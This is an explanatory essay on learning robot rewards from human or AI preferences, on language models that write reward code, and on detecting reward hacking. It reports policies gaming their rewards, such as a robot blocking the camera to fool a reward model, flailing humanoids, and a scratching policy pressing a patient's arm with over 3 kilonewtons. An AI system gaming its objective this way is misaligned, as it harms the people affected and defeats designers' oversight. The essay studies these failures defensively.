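A network can also learn to reward something unrelated to why people chose a clip. For example, all the clips in which the corridor robot waits for the talkers might come from an early policy that also drove slowly. The network could then fit every answer by rewarding slowness, and the robot would drive slowly even down an empty corridor. Researchers call this *causal confusion*. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien et al., 2023) found that training on such a reward pushes the robot into situations unlike those people compared, where the learned reward is high and the true reward is low.

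Asking people for their reasons may help. The PREDILECT experiments used explanations to get more information from each answer. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses them to work out what an answer was about. In its example, a person wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough for toys, but every query shows a large red box and a small blue one. The answers fit a preference for large boxes and a preference for red ones equally well, until the person adds "because it picks up the large box".

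A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, which the program treats as a direction. Another network turns each clip into a list of the same length. The program splits this list into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder, which splits the clip's reward in two:

reward = reward from the reason + remaining reward

Training uses the part of the reward tied to the reason to explain the person's choice. The stricter of two versions also penalises the squared difference between the two clips' remaining rewards, so colour can't easily explain the choice. A further penalty keeps the part tied to the reason from making up the whole reward, since the rest may contain other useful information about the task.

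The researchers tested this with a simulated arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube always had the same colour within each task during training, and the researchers swapped the colours for the test. The table shows how often the learned reward ranked the right clip higher when the task was to pick up the larger cube. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | Exact positions, two tasks | Camera images, two tasks | Camera images, four tasks |
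|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons alone | 60% | 17% | 53% |
| Reasons, without splitting the reward | 62% | 29% | 81% |
| Reasons, splitting the reward | 82% | 71% | 96% |

With camera images and two tasks, the ordinary method ranked the wrong clip higher five times out of six, so it had learned colour. Training on four tasks helped every method, which suggests that varied queries partly fix the problem even when people give no reasons. People may not need to explain every choice. In the test with exact positions, accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons included a reason.

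However, a program generated all the answers and reasons, and in the cube tasks the reason always named the true cause. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations may be noisy or expensive to collect. A person in the corridor might say "because it was slower" when they actually liked that the robot waited. The method would then make the confusion worse, because it is designed to tie the reward to the stated reason, in this case speed.

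### When people disagree

The people a robot affects may want different things. A delivery robot, for example, affects the company that owns it, the person waiting for the parcel and everyone it passes on the way. The people who answer the queries often belong to none of these groups. They may be researchers or paid online workers, who aren't affected if the robot is late or gets in people's way.

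Pooling people's answers hides disagreement between them. Suppose six of ten office workers always prefer the robot to wait for the talkers, and four always prefer it to drive through. Then 60% of the answers favour waiting, and the program learns a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. It would learn the same gap from ten people who each slightly favoured waiting and chose it 60% of the time. A robot trained on this reward alone would wait every time, even though four of the workers always want it to drive through.

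Adding a baseline can reverse the result. In the earlier example, the baseline favoured driving through by 0.32. At a preference weight of 0.2, the learned gap of 0.41 adds only 0.08 in favour of waiting, so the robot drives through against the wishes of the majority. It would wait only if more than 83% of answers favoured waiting. The learned gap shrinks as people disagree more, which gives the engineer's baseline more influence on what the robot does.

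Giving each person their own reward or adjustable weights avoids pooling different people's answers, but each person may give too few answers to learn from. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, therefore learn a small number of rewards, each for a group of people with similar preferences. This also leaves a company with fewer policies to check before using them.

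Their method, PREC, first trains a network on everyone's recorded motion, without using their judgements. It then alternates between assigning each person to the reward that best explains their answers and retraining each reward on the answers of the people assigned to it. Everyone else's answers keep a small weight, so that a group with few members doesn't produce an erratic reward. Finally, PREC trains one policy for each group.

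The researchers tested PREC on four simulated walking robots with 30 scripted users. Each user gave different weights to three qualities, such as saving energy, staying upright and walking regularly. Each user labelled 50 or 100 single clips as good or bad, rather than comparing pairs, and different users saw different clips. The researchers then scored the resulting policies by each user's weights and summarised the scores using the average, the average for the worst-off 30% of users, and the geometric mean, which penalises inequality.

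When the labels had no errors, dividing users into three or five groups led to the highest scores on all three measures for all four robots, beating both a single reward for everyone and a separate reward for each user. The advantage largely remained when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels. Separate rewards would probably do better if each user gave many more answers.

However, grouping did not serve everyone well. For the four-legged robot, the average score was 0.47 out of 1, but the worst-off 30% averaged 0.17. The experiments involved no real people, and Kim and colleagues leave tests with people and physical robots to future work.

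PREC suits a device such as a powered exoskeleton, which has one wearer at a time. The corridor robot affects several people at once, so assigning each of them a policy doesn't determine what the robot should do when they meet. The designer still needs a rule for combining their interests, and the three measures can lead to different choices. The scores in this table are invented.

| Policy | Owner | Recipient | Talkers | Average | Worst-off | Geometric mean |
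|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through | 9 | 9 | 2 | **6.7** | 2 | 5.5 |
| Wait | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | **6** | **6.3** |

The average favours driving through, while the other two measures favour waiting. But there are two talkers, and if the designer counts them separately, the average becomes 5.5 for driving through and 6.5 for waiting. Whom the designer counts can therefore matter as much as people's answers, and the designer has to decide this before the program can combine their scores.

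## Can AI models write or judge the reward in people's place?

One reason to collect people's comparisons is that hand-written rewards turn out badly, but that reason may be becoming outdated. Large language models can now write reward functions as code, and on many simulated tasks, robots trained on these rewards do better than robots trained on rewards that researchers wrote. If a program can draft, test and revise dozens of rewards, engineers can skip most of the trial and error they now rely on, and people might not have to compare any clips.

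### How a language model designs a reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, introduced the loop that most later systems follow:

1. A language model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. A program trains a policy on each of them.
3. The program scores each policy with a *fitness function*, a fixed measure of success such as whether the object reached its target.
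4. The program keeps the reward whose policy scored best, and reports how each term of that reward changed during training.
5. The language model uses the report to write 16 revised rewards, and the program trains again.

The researchers ran five searches per task, each lasting five rounds, so the program could try up to 400 rewards for a task. The reports matter because a fitness score doesn't show why a reward failed. Without the reports, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

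Across 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards beat the researchers' own on 83% of tasks. Eureka was at a disadvantage because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the researchers' rewards, but it had an advantage in choosing its best reward with the same fitness function that graded the final result. When Eureka started from the researchers' rewards, it improved on them in every task tested, however good or bad they were. Ma and colleagues suspect that designers usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them, which fits experts' trouble with weights and sums.

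Someone still has to supply the fitness function. For the corridor robot, it might be the share of parcels that arrive without a collision. The search would then find a reward that trains a quick and reliable robot, but the fitness function would not penalize that robot for driving between two people who are talking. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) calls the need for a fitness function a chicken-and-egg problem, because anyone who could write a good one could arguably write a good reward too. This objection is fair when the goal includes politeness, but too strong for a task like opening a door, where success is easy to check but hard to learn from.

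### Judging the robot on video

An AI model that watches the robot can replace a fitness function. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The model splits the written instruction into subtasks and writes rewards with a term for each. After training, it looks at recordings of each policy, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score. The program keeps the reward whose policy has the highest average score, and the model revises both the reward and the list of subtasks.

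In one task, a simulated humanoid had to stand behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package to the target instead. With an early reward from the Reward Design Agent, the robot leaned its chest on the package. The model scored the subtask of placing both hands on the package at 0.5 and flagged weak hand contact. It then rewrote the reward so that moving the package forward earned nothing unless both hands touched it. The robot's score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the search.

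The table gives averages for 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks.

| Reward | Tabletop: follows instruction | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: follows instruction | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Researchers' dense reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The success figures come from the simulators, but the scores for how well the robots followed the instruction come from another AI model, GPT-4.1, which rated videos of the finished robots. No people checked those ratings. If GPT-4.1 overlooks the same faults as GPT-5, the model that guided the search, those scores will be too high.

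The instruction also supplied much of the detail the reward needed, since it told the robot to stand behind the package and maintain contact. This method might work well for a corridor robot if its designer wrote "do not drive between people who are talking", but a designer who wrote only "take the parcel to the door" would be relying on the model to infer that a requirement was missing.

### Which version of the loop works best?

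Later systems changed the loop in many ways, and their results were hard to compare because each team used its own tasks, models and training set-up. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, introduces a benchmark called BIRD that runs the different versions under the same conditions. Its software covers 14 published methods, and the researchers compared six:

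- Eureka
- the Reward Design Agent
- REvolve, which keeps a varied population of rewards instead of only the best
- RF-Agent, which explores revisions as branches of a tree
- R*, which also inserts parts of one earlier reward into another
- CARD, which writes one reward at a time and can reject it before training if it ranks recorded failures above successes

The tests covered 21 simulated tasks. Ten were robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection, five used simple robots in the MuJoCo simulator, four came from Assistax, in which a robot helps a patient, and two came from HumanoidBench, in which a humanoid walks or crawls. Every method except CARD trained 40 policies per search, and Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. REvolve used the benchmark's own measure of success instead of the human judgements it normally uses.

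REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and the Reward Design Agent did best on HumanoidBench. No other method consistently beat the rest. Gains shrank with further rounds of revision, probably because the model was mostly adjusting the weights of terms it had already written.

The researchers then tested 30 separate design choices on nine tasks, adding each to whichever of Eureka, the Reward Design Agent and CARD it could apply to. Only four clearly helped:

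- evaluating each policy at the point in training where it scored highest on its own reward, rather than at the end
- summarising the feedback that the model receives
- using task success as the fitness score
- showing the model the last four turns of its earlier work

Many of the other 26, including several of the researchers' own ideas, had small or uncertain effects.

They also built two new recipes, starting from the Reward Design Agent and trying 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks. The recipe they kept, ERA-U, adds five design choices, including having the model describe its idea before writing the code and giving the judge numbers from the simulator as well as video frames. ERA-U never uses the benchmark's score or reward during the search. ERA-S is the same, except that it ranks candidates by the benchmark's reward.

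ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second when the researchers pooled all 21 tasks, and the order held when they left out the tasks used in development. ERA-S clearly beat REvolve, and ERA-U clearly beat the Reward Design Agent. ERA-U's lead over REvolve is less certain, because the paper elsewhere excludes REvolve from the methods ERA-U outranked. The recipes came from a small search, so better ones are probably easy to find.

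This is an encouraging sign that people could stop writing rewards. A fairly simple loop works on many tasks, and more computing power and better models should improve it. But BIRD compares automated methods with each other, so the evidence that they beat people still comes from studies like Eureka.

### What the high scores looked like

Two of the BIRD researchers watched 257 clips of trained robots without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated how fully the robot completed the task and how naturally it behaved. The table shows the rank correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmark's scores, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

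| Tasks | Clips | Agreement with benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 |

Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, but they made the robot flail its way forward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that this wasn't an oddity of training, the researchers wrote two simple control programs by hand. One made the robot hop while facing backwards, and the other made it rock in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies.

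A policy for scratching a patient's itch also scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed the simulated patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. A separate reward in the same benchmark, meant to represent the patient's preferences, gave this policy a poor score.

The study is very small, so its figures could change considerably with more people and more tasks. Both raters were among the paper's authors, and they both rated completion on only 24 clips. The uncertainty range for Assistax runs from 0 to 0.76, and HumanoidBench contributed only two tasks. The raters also agreed less about naturalness (0.54) than about completion (0.83).

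Some of the findings don't depend on the number of raters. The two hand-written programs prove that a robot can collect most of the walking and crawling reward without moving as a person would. The simulator measured the force on the patient's arm, so nobody had to judge it. A larger panel is also very unlikely to decide that hopping backwards is a normal way to walk. But a larger study could change the estimate of how often such behavior occurs. Only 11 of the 75 clips that raters considered successful, or 15%, looked clearly unnatural.

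The scratching robot also gives reason to doubt human comparisons. On Assistax, raters gave higher completion scores than the benchmark did because the camera often didn't show whether the tool had touched its target. People comparing two clips could therefore miss a dangerous force as easily as an AI model could.

The researchers also compared the AI judge's ratings with the benchmark's scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's completion ratings differed from the benchmark's scores by about 0.23 on average, for good and bad policies alike. The judge's ratings were about as close as people's on poor policies, but differed by about 0.42 on average on the highest-scoring ones. Faults in the benchmark may explain part of this gap, since marking down a humanoid for rocking also moves the judge's rating away from the benchmark's score. But if the judge really is weakest on good policies, a search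 that depends on it will have trouble improving a robot that already does fairly well.

### AI models as judges of pairs

An AI model can also take a person's place in the comparison method. According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a system called RL-VLM-F showed that this works. A vision-language model receives a description of the task and one image from each of two runs, and picks the image closer to the goal. The program then fits a reward to the answers with the Bradley-Terry formula, as it would with human answers. Comparisons suit AI models for the same reason they suit people. According to *TrustRoboReward* (2026), models' comparisons agree with human judgement better than their numerical scores do.

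Accuracy depends on the model and the task. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several models on 100 pairs of images per task. The best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was right more than 70% of the time on every task.

Some mistakes are systematic. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) showed small models every pair of images in both orders. On the four Meta-World tasks, the models chose the second image at least 80% of the time. Since the better image comes second in half the cases, a model with this bias can be right in at most 70% of all cases (the 50% in which the better image is second, plus 20% in which it is first). A designer could ask about each pair in both orders and discard the pairs for which the preferred image changes with the order, but at an 80% bias at most 40% of the pairs would remain.

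That paper limits the harm by using the answers only for potential-based shaping. Even when the labels were close to random guesses, the robots did no worse than robots trained on the sparse reward alone, whereas RL-VLM-F had no such protection. But because shaping can't change which policy is best, an AI judge used this way couldn't teach the corridor robot to wait for the talkers.

A single image can also leave out what people care about. If two runs both end with the robot at the door, the final frames look the same even if the robot drove between people who were talking in one of them. Video helps, at least when the model has learned to use it. *Robometer* (2026) trained a model to compare whole recordings and improved accuracy by 27% over RL-VLM-F, which compared final frames, on pairs of recordings that differed in quality.

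*From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026) tests something much closer to the corridor. It showed 54 people pictures of real scenes with three or four possible paths drawn on them, and asked which path they would take while respecting social norms. A vision-language model answered the same question 12 times per picture. Its two most frequent choices matched the main human choices in most scenes. The result is promising, but the test is easy, since two random picks from three or four paths would include the most popular one 50% to 67% of the time.

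Most of these tests used small or older models, and current models probably make fewer mistakes. But better image recognition won't help a model judge a force or a sound that the recording doesn't contain.

### A designed reward with a learned residual

A language model can write the baseline and a vision-language model can supply the comparisons, so neither task requires a person. Ni, Lu and Cai (2026) built such a system for robot arms in *CoRe*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

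In Ni and colleagues' system, GPT-4.1 mini writes four versions of the baseline reward in each of five rounds. Eureka would keep the version whose policy completes the task best. In a nail-hammering task, this method favours a reward with a large weight on the nail's position, and the robot may learn to hit the nail with the hammer's handle. Ni and colleagues instead keep the version that agrees best with the AI judge's comparisons. This is also faster because the program can check a reward against stored comparisons without training a new policy.

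The learned part, called the residual reward, is a network that scores camera images. Gemini 2.0 Flash compares pairs of video clips and estimates how important each frame is. These estimates help the network learn which moments decided each comparison. The program limits each reward to between −0.5 and 0.5 per step and adds the two.

The network is called a residual, but according to the paper it is trained on the comparisons without the baseline, which the program adds afterwards. It therefore works more like a preference reward in a trade-off than like Cao and colleagues' correction term, which is trained with the baseline taken into account.

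The researchers tested the system on seven simulated tasks with rigid objects and three with cloth, rope or water. The table shows average success on the seven rigid-object tasks.

| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| Written code, first version | 53.2% |
| Written code, after four rounds of selection | 83.4% |
| Residual alone | 59.0% |
| Both together | 99.0% |
| Eureka | 75.5% |
| Researchers' dense reward | 99.3% |

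Combining the code and the residual clearly works better than using either alone, which supports keeping a baseline whether a person or an AI model writes it. On the cloth task, the residual alone did much better than the code alone, probably because the shape of a folded cloth is hard to describe in a formula.

In the last two rows, the hand-written rewards easily beat Eureka's, so AI models don't always write better rewards than people. This version of Eureka used a small model and could try only 20 rewards, so the result doesn't contradict the 2023 findings. But it suggests that the outcome depends a lot on how carefully the benchmark's designers wrote their rewards and how many rewards the program can try.

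The researchers also ran the trained policies on a physical UR5 arm, with 20 attempts per task. The arm opened a drawer in 90% of attempts, turned a dial in 70% and hammered in 80%, compared with 80%, 45% and 35% for the best competing methods. The system also did best at folding a cloth and straightening a rope.

A full training run cost an average of 37 US cents in model fees and took a little over two hours. The judge gave between 150 and 500 answers per task. A person taking ten seconds per answer would need about 83 minutes to give 500, so the direct saving on one task is modest, though it adds up for a company with hundreds of tasks.

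The judge's answer counted as right if it chose the clip that had got further with the task. The judge was right 51.5% of the time and wrong 15.0% of the time, and it had no preference in the other 33.5%. When it did choose a clip, it was wrong nearly 23% of the time. The robots still learned well, perhaps because many of the errors involved clips that were almost equally good. No person compared any clips, so the experiments don't show whether the judge's answers match what people would prefer when two robots both succeed.

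### Putting people back in the loop

REvolve, in its original form, keeps people in charge of the selection. GPT-4 writes 16 rewards per generation, and a program trains a policy on each. People then watch pairs of videos, each 30 to 40 seconds long, choose the better one and tick boxes for what was good or bad. The program turns the choices into Elo ratings, the chess version of the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the chance that people prefer policy A to policy B as

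P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is A's rating minus B's. Rewards with high ratings are more likely to become parents of the next generation. GPT-4 changes one term of a parent or combines terms from two, guided by people's comments.

In each of seven generations, ten people each compared 20 pairs, giving 1,400 answers. Hazra and colleagues tested the method on simulated driving, a running humanoid and a robot hand opening a door. They asked new people to compare the final policies.

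| Reward | Driving | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve with people | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve with an automatic score | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with people | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Experts' reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Taken at face value, these ratings mean that people would prefer REvolve's policy to the one trained on the experts' reward about 74% of the time, and to the automatic version 57% to 60% of the time. Most of the gain over the experts therefore came without human answers. The answers added a smaller improvement, which is uncertain because the researchers ran each search only twice.

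Human selection is slow here. The 1,400 comparisons took at least 23 hours if people watched the two videos in each pair one after the other. Training one generation of driving policies also took about 50 hours on 16 powerful graphics processors. But the designer gets a reward function in readable code and can see which behaviors it rewards, which is much harder with a learned network.

People can also give feedback in their own words. Ma and colleagues had a person describe how a simulated humanoid's running should change, and the language model revised the reward accordingly. Most of the 20 people who compared the results preferred this humanoid to the one with the best automatic score, even though it ran a little slower.

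Other systems use fewer human answers. In *CLIFT* (2026), a vision-language model proposes 12 sets of step-by-step rewards for each recorded run of a humanoid, and a small number of human comparisons determine which sets the program keeps. In *Preference VLM* (2025), the model labels pairs, and people label only those it is uncertain about. That works if the model is uncertain when it is wrong, but *DAPPER* (2025) found that such models are often overconfident. For example, a model might confidently prefer a robot that delivers a parcel sooner by passing between people talking in a corridor, and the system would then not ask those people for their preference.

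### What the description and the video leave out

AI models can already do much of reward engineering. They can write reward terms, try many combinations of weights, and detect when a reward isn't training the robot. An engineer who knows how to measure success has little reason to tune a reward by hand before trying this kind of automated loop. The corridor robot's baseline should probably come from such a loop, so that people can spend their time on what it misses.

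Collecting preferences is harder to replace, because success at these tasks depends on a description or score that someone supplied. BIRD's walking robots scored well on their benchmark, but it used the wrong measure because it did not account for how natural their behaviour was. The researchers expect the gap between score and natural behaviour to widen as these methods get stronger, unless the objective or the feedback includes naturalness.

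AI models have some common sense about what descriptions leave out. If a designer asked one what people in an office corridor might mind, its answer would very likely include interrupted conversations, which the designer could then add to the instruction. The reward code would still need a way to recognise a conversation, because these systems generally let the model use only the quantities the simulator provides. A vision-language model could recognise one from video if the camera showed enough of the scene.

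Common sense is also about people in general, but a robot works among particular people. In the study of walking paths, people looking at the same picture chose different routes. Even a model that always picked the most popular route would have gone against many people's choices, and only their own answers could show how much they minded.

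## How can a learned reward be checked, and what should not be left to it?

Whether people or AI models compare the clips, the designer still has to check the learned reward. The usual test is to hold back some comparisons, fit the reward network to the rest, and count how many of the held-back answers it predicts correctly. This test detects a network that has learned nothing, but it can miss the faults that matter most.

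In an invented example, office workers compare 1,000 pairs of corridor runs. The program fits a network to 800 of their answers, and it correctly predicts 190 of the other 200, or 95%. The workers preferred runs in which the robot disturbed nobody, and the network learned this preference as a high reward for driving where nobody is standing.

| Behaviour | Share of recorded runs | Learned score |
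|---|---|---|
| Drives between the talkers | 50% | 2 |
| Takes the side passage | 30% | 6 |
| Waits, then passes behind | 20% | 7 |
| Edges up to the talkers until they leave, then drives down the empty corridor | 0% | **9** |

The workers would probably dislike the last behaviour most, but no test pair includes it, so the network would get 95% whether it scored that behaviour 9 or −9. Even if the behaviour occurred in one run out of 1,000, only about one pair in 500 would include it, and getting all of those pairs wrong would lower the network's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. But training favours whatever scores highest, so the finished robot would drive people out of the corridor on every delivery.

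This has happened with a real learned reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) cites a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the reward model.

### Two definitions of reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues ask whether improving a policy on one reward could ever make it worse on another. They call two rewards *hackable* if the set of policies under consideration contains two policies, π and π′, with

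J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two rewards. If J₁ is the learned reward and J₂ the true objective, moving from π to π′ looks like progress but makes things worse.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two choices of rooms in the opposite order from the owner. But such a reversal appears once the robot may act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic half the time, earns an average of 0.5 on this reward and 1.5 from the owner. One that cleans only the attic earns 1 on both.

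Skalse and colleagues show that this problem is general. They prove that if every policy is allowed, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. A learned reward will almost never meet this condition. They suggest that such rewards may be better as aids to learning than as specifications to maximise, but add that their definition is conservative because it counts even a reversed ranking of two terrible policies that training might never reach.

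The definition is still useful for a short list of policies. A designer can save ten policies during training and ask people to compare them. If people clearly prefer one policy to another that the learned reward scores higher, the reward is hackable. If no such pair turns up, the designer has learned only that the reward ranks these ten policies correctly.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a more forgiving definition with two parts. It starts from a reference policy, which they call the base policy. A reward R̃ is a reasonable stand-in for the true reward R if the two have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Hacking then occurs when a policy π trained on R̃ does worse than the reference policy on the true reward:

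J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R)

Held-out comparisons test only the first part of this definition. A reward that predicts new answers about familiar behaviour probably correlates with the true reward on that behaviour. To test the second part, people have to compare the trained robot with the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, whose guarantee for repaired rewards rules out hacking in this sense, note that the definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Its weakness is that the threshold depends on how good the reference policy is. If the reference policy is an old controller that was rude, a new robot can be nearly as rude without meeting the definition of reward hacking.

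Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how far a policy can safely move from the reference. If G is the improvement on the stand-in reward and the true improvement is T, both measured in standard deviations, then

T ≥ (1/r) × [G − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ² measures how differently the robot spends its time under the new policy and the reference policy. It is 1 if the robot now spends all its time in half of the situations it visited under the reference policy, twice as often in each, and 4 if it keeps to a fifth of them. With r = 0.8 and G = 1, the true improvement is at least 0.5 when χ² is 1. When χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the robot may have got worse. If the robot reaches situations it never visited under the reference policy, as in the trick of driving people away, there is no guarantee.

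They turned the bound into a training method that subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The table shows the median true reward on the four tasks that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used for reward repair. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | Trained on the flawed reward | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
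| Merging traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In all four tasks, the flawed reward correlated with the true one under the reference policy, but the correlation broke down during training. The penalty worked well, but the table shows results only for the best penalty strength in each task. The researchers could identify that strength because they knew the true reward. A designer would have to choose it by asking people about the results. The penalty would also hold back a robot whose best behaviour is very different from the old controller's.

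### Comparing two rankings

A designer can check a reward before training any robot on it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which measures how closely a reward's ranking of trajectories matches a person's. It is a standard rank correlation:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

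P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

In their example, a car has four options: a safe drive (a return of 10), staying parked (0), a crash (−50), and a policy that drives safely nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes. That policy's average return is 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would presumably rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

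Without ties, the coefficient is twice the share of correct pairs minus one, so 95% accuracy gives 0.90. It depends on which trajectories are compared. Suppose a person ranks 11 ordinary corridor runs and the learned reward agrees on all 55 pairs, for a coefficient of 1. The designer then adds one run in which the robot drives the talkers away. If the reward ranks that run first and the person ranks it last, 11 of the 66 pairs are wrong and the coefficient falls to 0.67.

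Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend using different kinds of trajectories, and collected theirs from policies partly trained on different rewards. In their small test task, coefficients from 12 trajectories closely tracked those from 1,200. They also prove that rescaling the reward or adding potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient, provided the trajectories start from the same conditions. Complete runs of different lengths can also reveal a wrong constant in the reward.

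A study with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning tested whether the coefficient helps designers. The task was a version of the hungry-and-thirsty game, for which experts had earlier written many faulty rewards. Participants saw videos of 12 runs and an expert's ranking of them, and repeatedly chose the better of two rewards.

| Information about each reward | Better reward chosen | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
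|---|---|---|
| The reward only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Reward and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Reward, coefficient and a plot of the two rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

With the reward alone, more than half the participants chose no better than chance. Participants also took longer on average, though the difference was not statistically significant and the times exclude the work of producing the ranking.

The "expert" was the game's own measure of success, which the researchers also used to decide which reward was better. The study therefore shows that designers can use an accurate ranking well, but not that a person would rank robot runs accurately. Two participants' least favorite option was the coefficient without the plot, which they found too condensed. Their complaint seems right, because the designer of the corridor robot needs to see which run the reward misjudged before deciding what to do about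 it. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the measure from tuning written rewards to learning rewards.

### An order for the checks

Some checks need only a few minutes of watching, while others need new training runs or new people, so it makes sense to do the cheap ones first. (If there is a hand-written baseline, the sanity checks of Knox and colleagues are cheaper still.)

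The designer can start by scoring every stored run with the learned reward and watching the twenty that score highest. The stored runs should include early, clumsy ones and some with deliberate misbehavior, which the designer can produce by steering the simulated robot by hand. If the highest-scoring runs look bad, the reward favors the wrong behavior. If they are all unusually long or short, the constant is probably wrong.

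Next, the designer freezes the reward and trains a new robot on it from random weights, preferably several times. In the usual loop the reward and the policy change together, so the robot may have learned some of its good behaviour from an earlier version of the reward. For example, early answers may have taught the robot not to spin on the spot. If hardly any later clips show spinning, the network's score for it can drift upwards. Nobody notices because the existing robot never spins, but a new robot will try spinning in its first minute.

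Training for longer than planned, or with a larger network, shows whether the reward still works when the policy is optimised harder. Reward hacking can start suddenly. Skalse and colleagues describe a pattern in which the true reward and the reward being optimised rise together until the true reward collapses while the other keeps climbing. They also mention a simulated running robot that, with better optimisation, began to cartwheel and scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. The repaired reward for insulin dosing described earlier also failed only after extra training. The designer should save policies during training and have people compare early ones with late ones, since the learned score will not reveal the collapse.

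The designer can then change the surroundings, for example by widening the corridor, having three people talk instead of two, or varying the clothes and lighting. These changes reveal whether the reward depends on something that only happened to accompany good behaviour, such as the colour of the cube in the experiments on giving reasons. When the robot fails in a new setting, the designer can check the learned reward's score for the failed run to find the fault. A high score means the reward is wrong, while a low score suggests that the reward is right and the policy needs more practice.

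The last check should use people who gave none of the training answers, including some who will have to walk past the robot. They should compare the new controller with the old one without knowing which is which, ideally in the real corridor. This can reveal opinions that only the original group held, and problems the clips didn't show, such as noise. It also directly tests for reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it.

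If a check fails, the designer can collect comparisons that cover the failure and fit the reward again. The designer then needs to repeat the earlier checks, because the new comparisons can change scores in other situations.

Passing all five is still weak evidence about rare events. To be 95% confident that a robot misbehaves in fewer than 1% of runs, someone has to watch about 300 runs without seeing a failure. Even a 1% failure rate would mean about one failure every two days at 50 deliveries a day, which may be tolerable if the robot interrupts a conversation but not if it breaks someone's wrist.

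### What a weighted sum can trade away

Suppose the reward includes a penalty of 3 for passing a person too fast. The robot slows down, because the resulting four-step delay lowers its discounted reward by only about 0.24. Then the hospital needs an emergency drug, and somebody multiplies the reward for arriving by 20. The delay now reduces the reward by about 4.8, which is more than the penalty, so the robot speeds past people even though nobody decided to relax the speed limit. An error of a few points in the learned reward could have the same effect.

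A larger penalty only moves the point at which breaking the limit pays. The alternative is a constraint, which keeps the limit out of the sum:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b

where C(π) is the average cost of the policy's violations and b is the amount allowed. A common way to solve this is to give violations a weight that rises for as long as the robot exceeds b, so that training sets the weight instead of a person.

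Even this limits only the average across runs. A robot that presses with no force in nine runs and 500 newtons in the tenth meets an average limit of 50 newtons. A limit that must hold every time requires a check on each action before the robot carries it out.

Contact force and speed near people are well suited to fixed limits. The robot can measure both, engineers can state a threshold for each, and no delivery justifies exceeding it. A force limit alone would have prevented the simulated robot from pressing a patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons while scoring well. Interrupting conversations is less suited to a fixed limit, because the robot can't reliably detect when it is interrupting and sometimes has good reason to do so.

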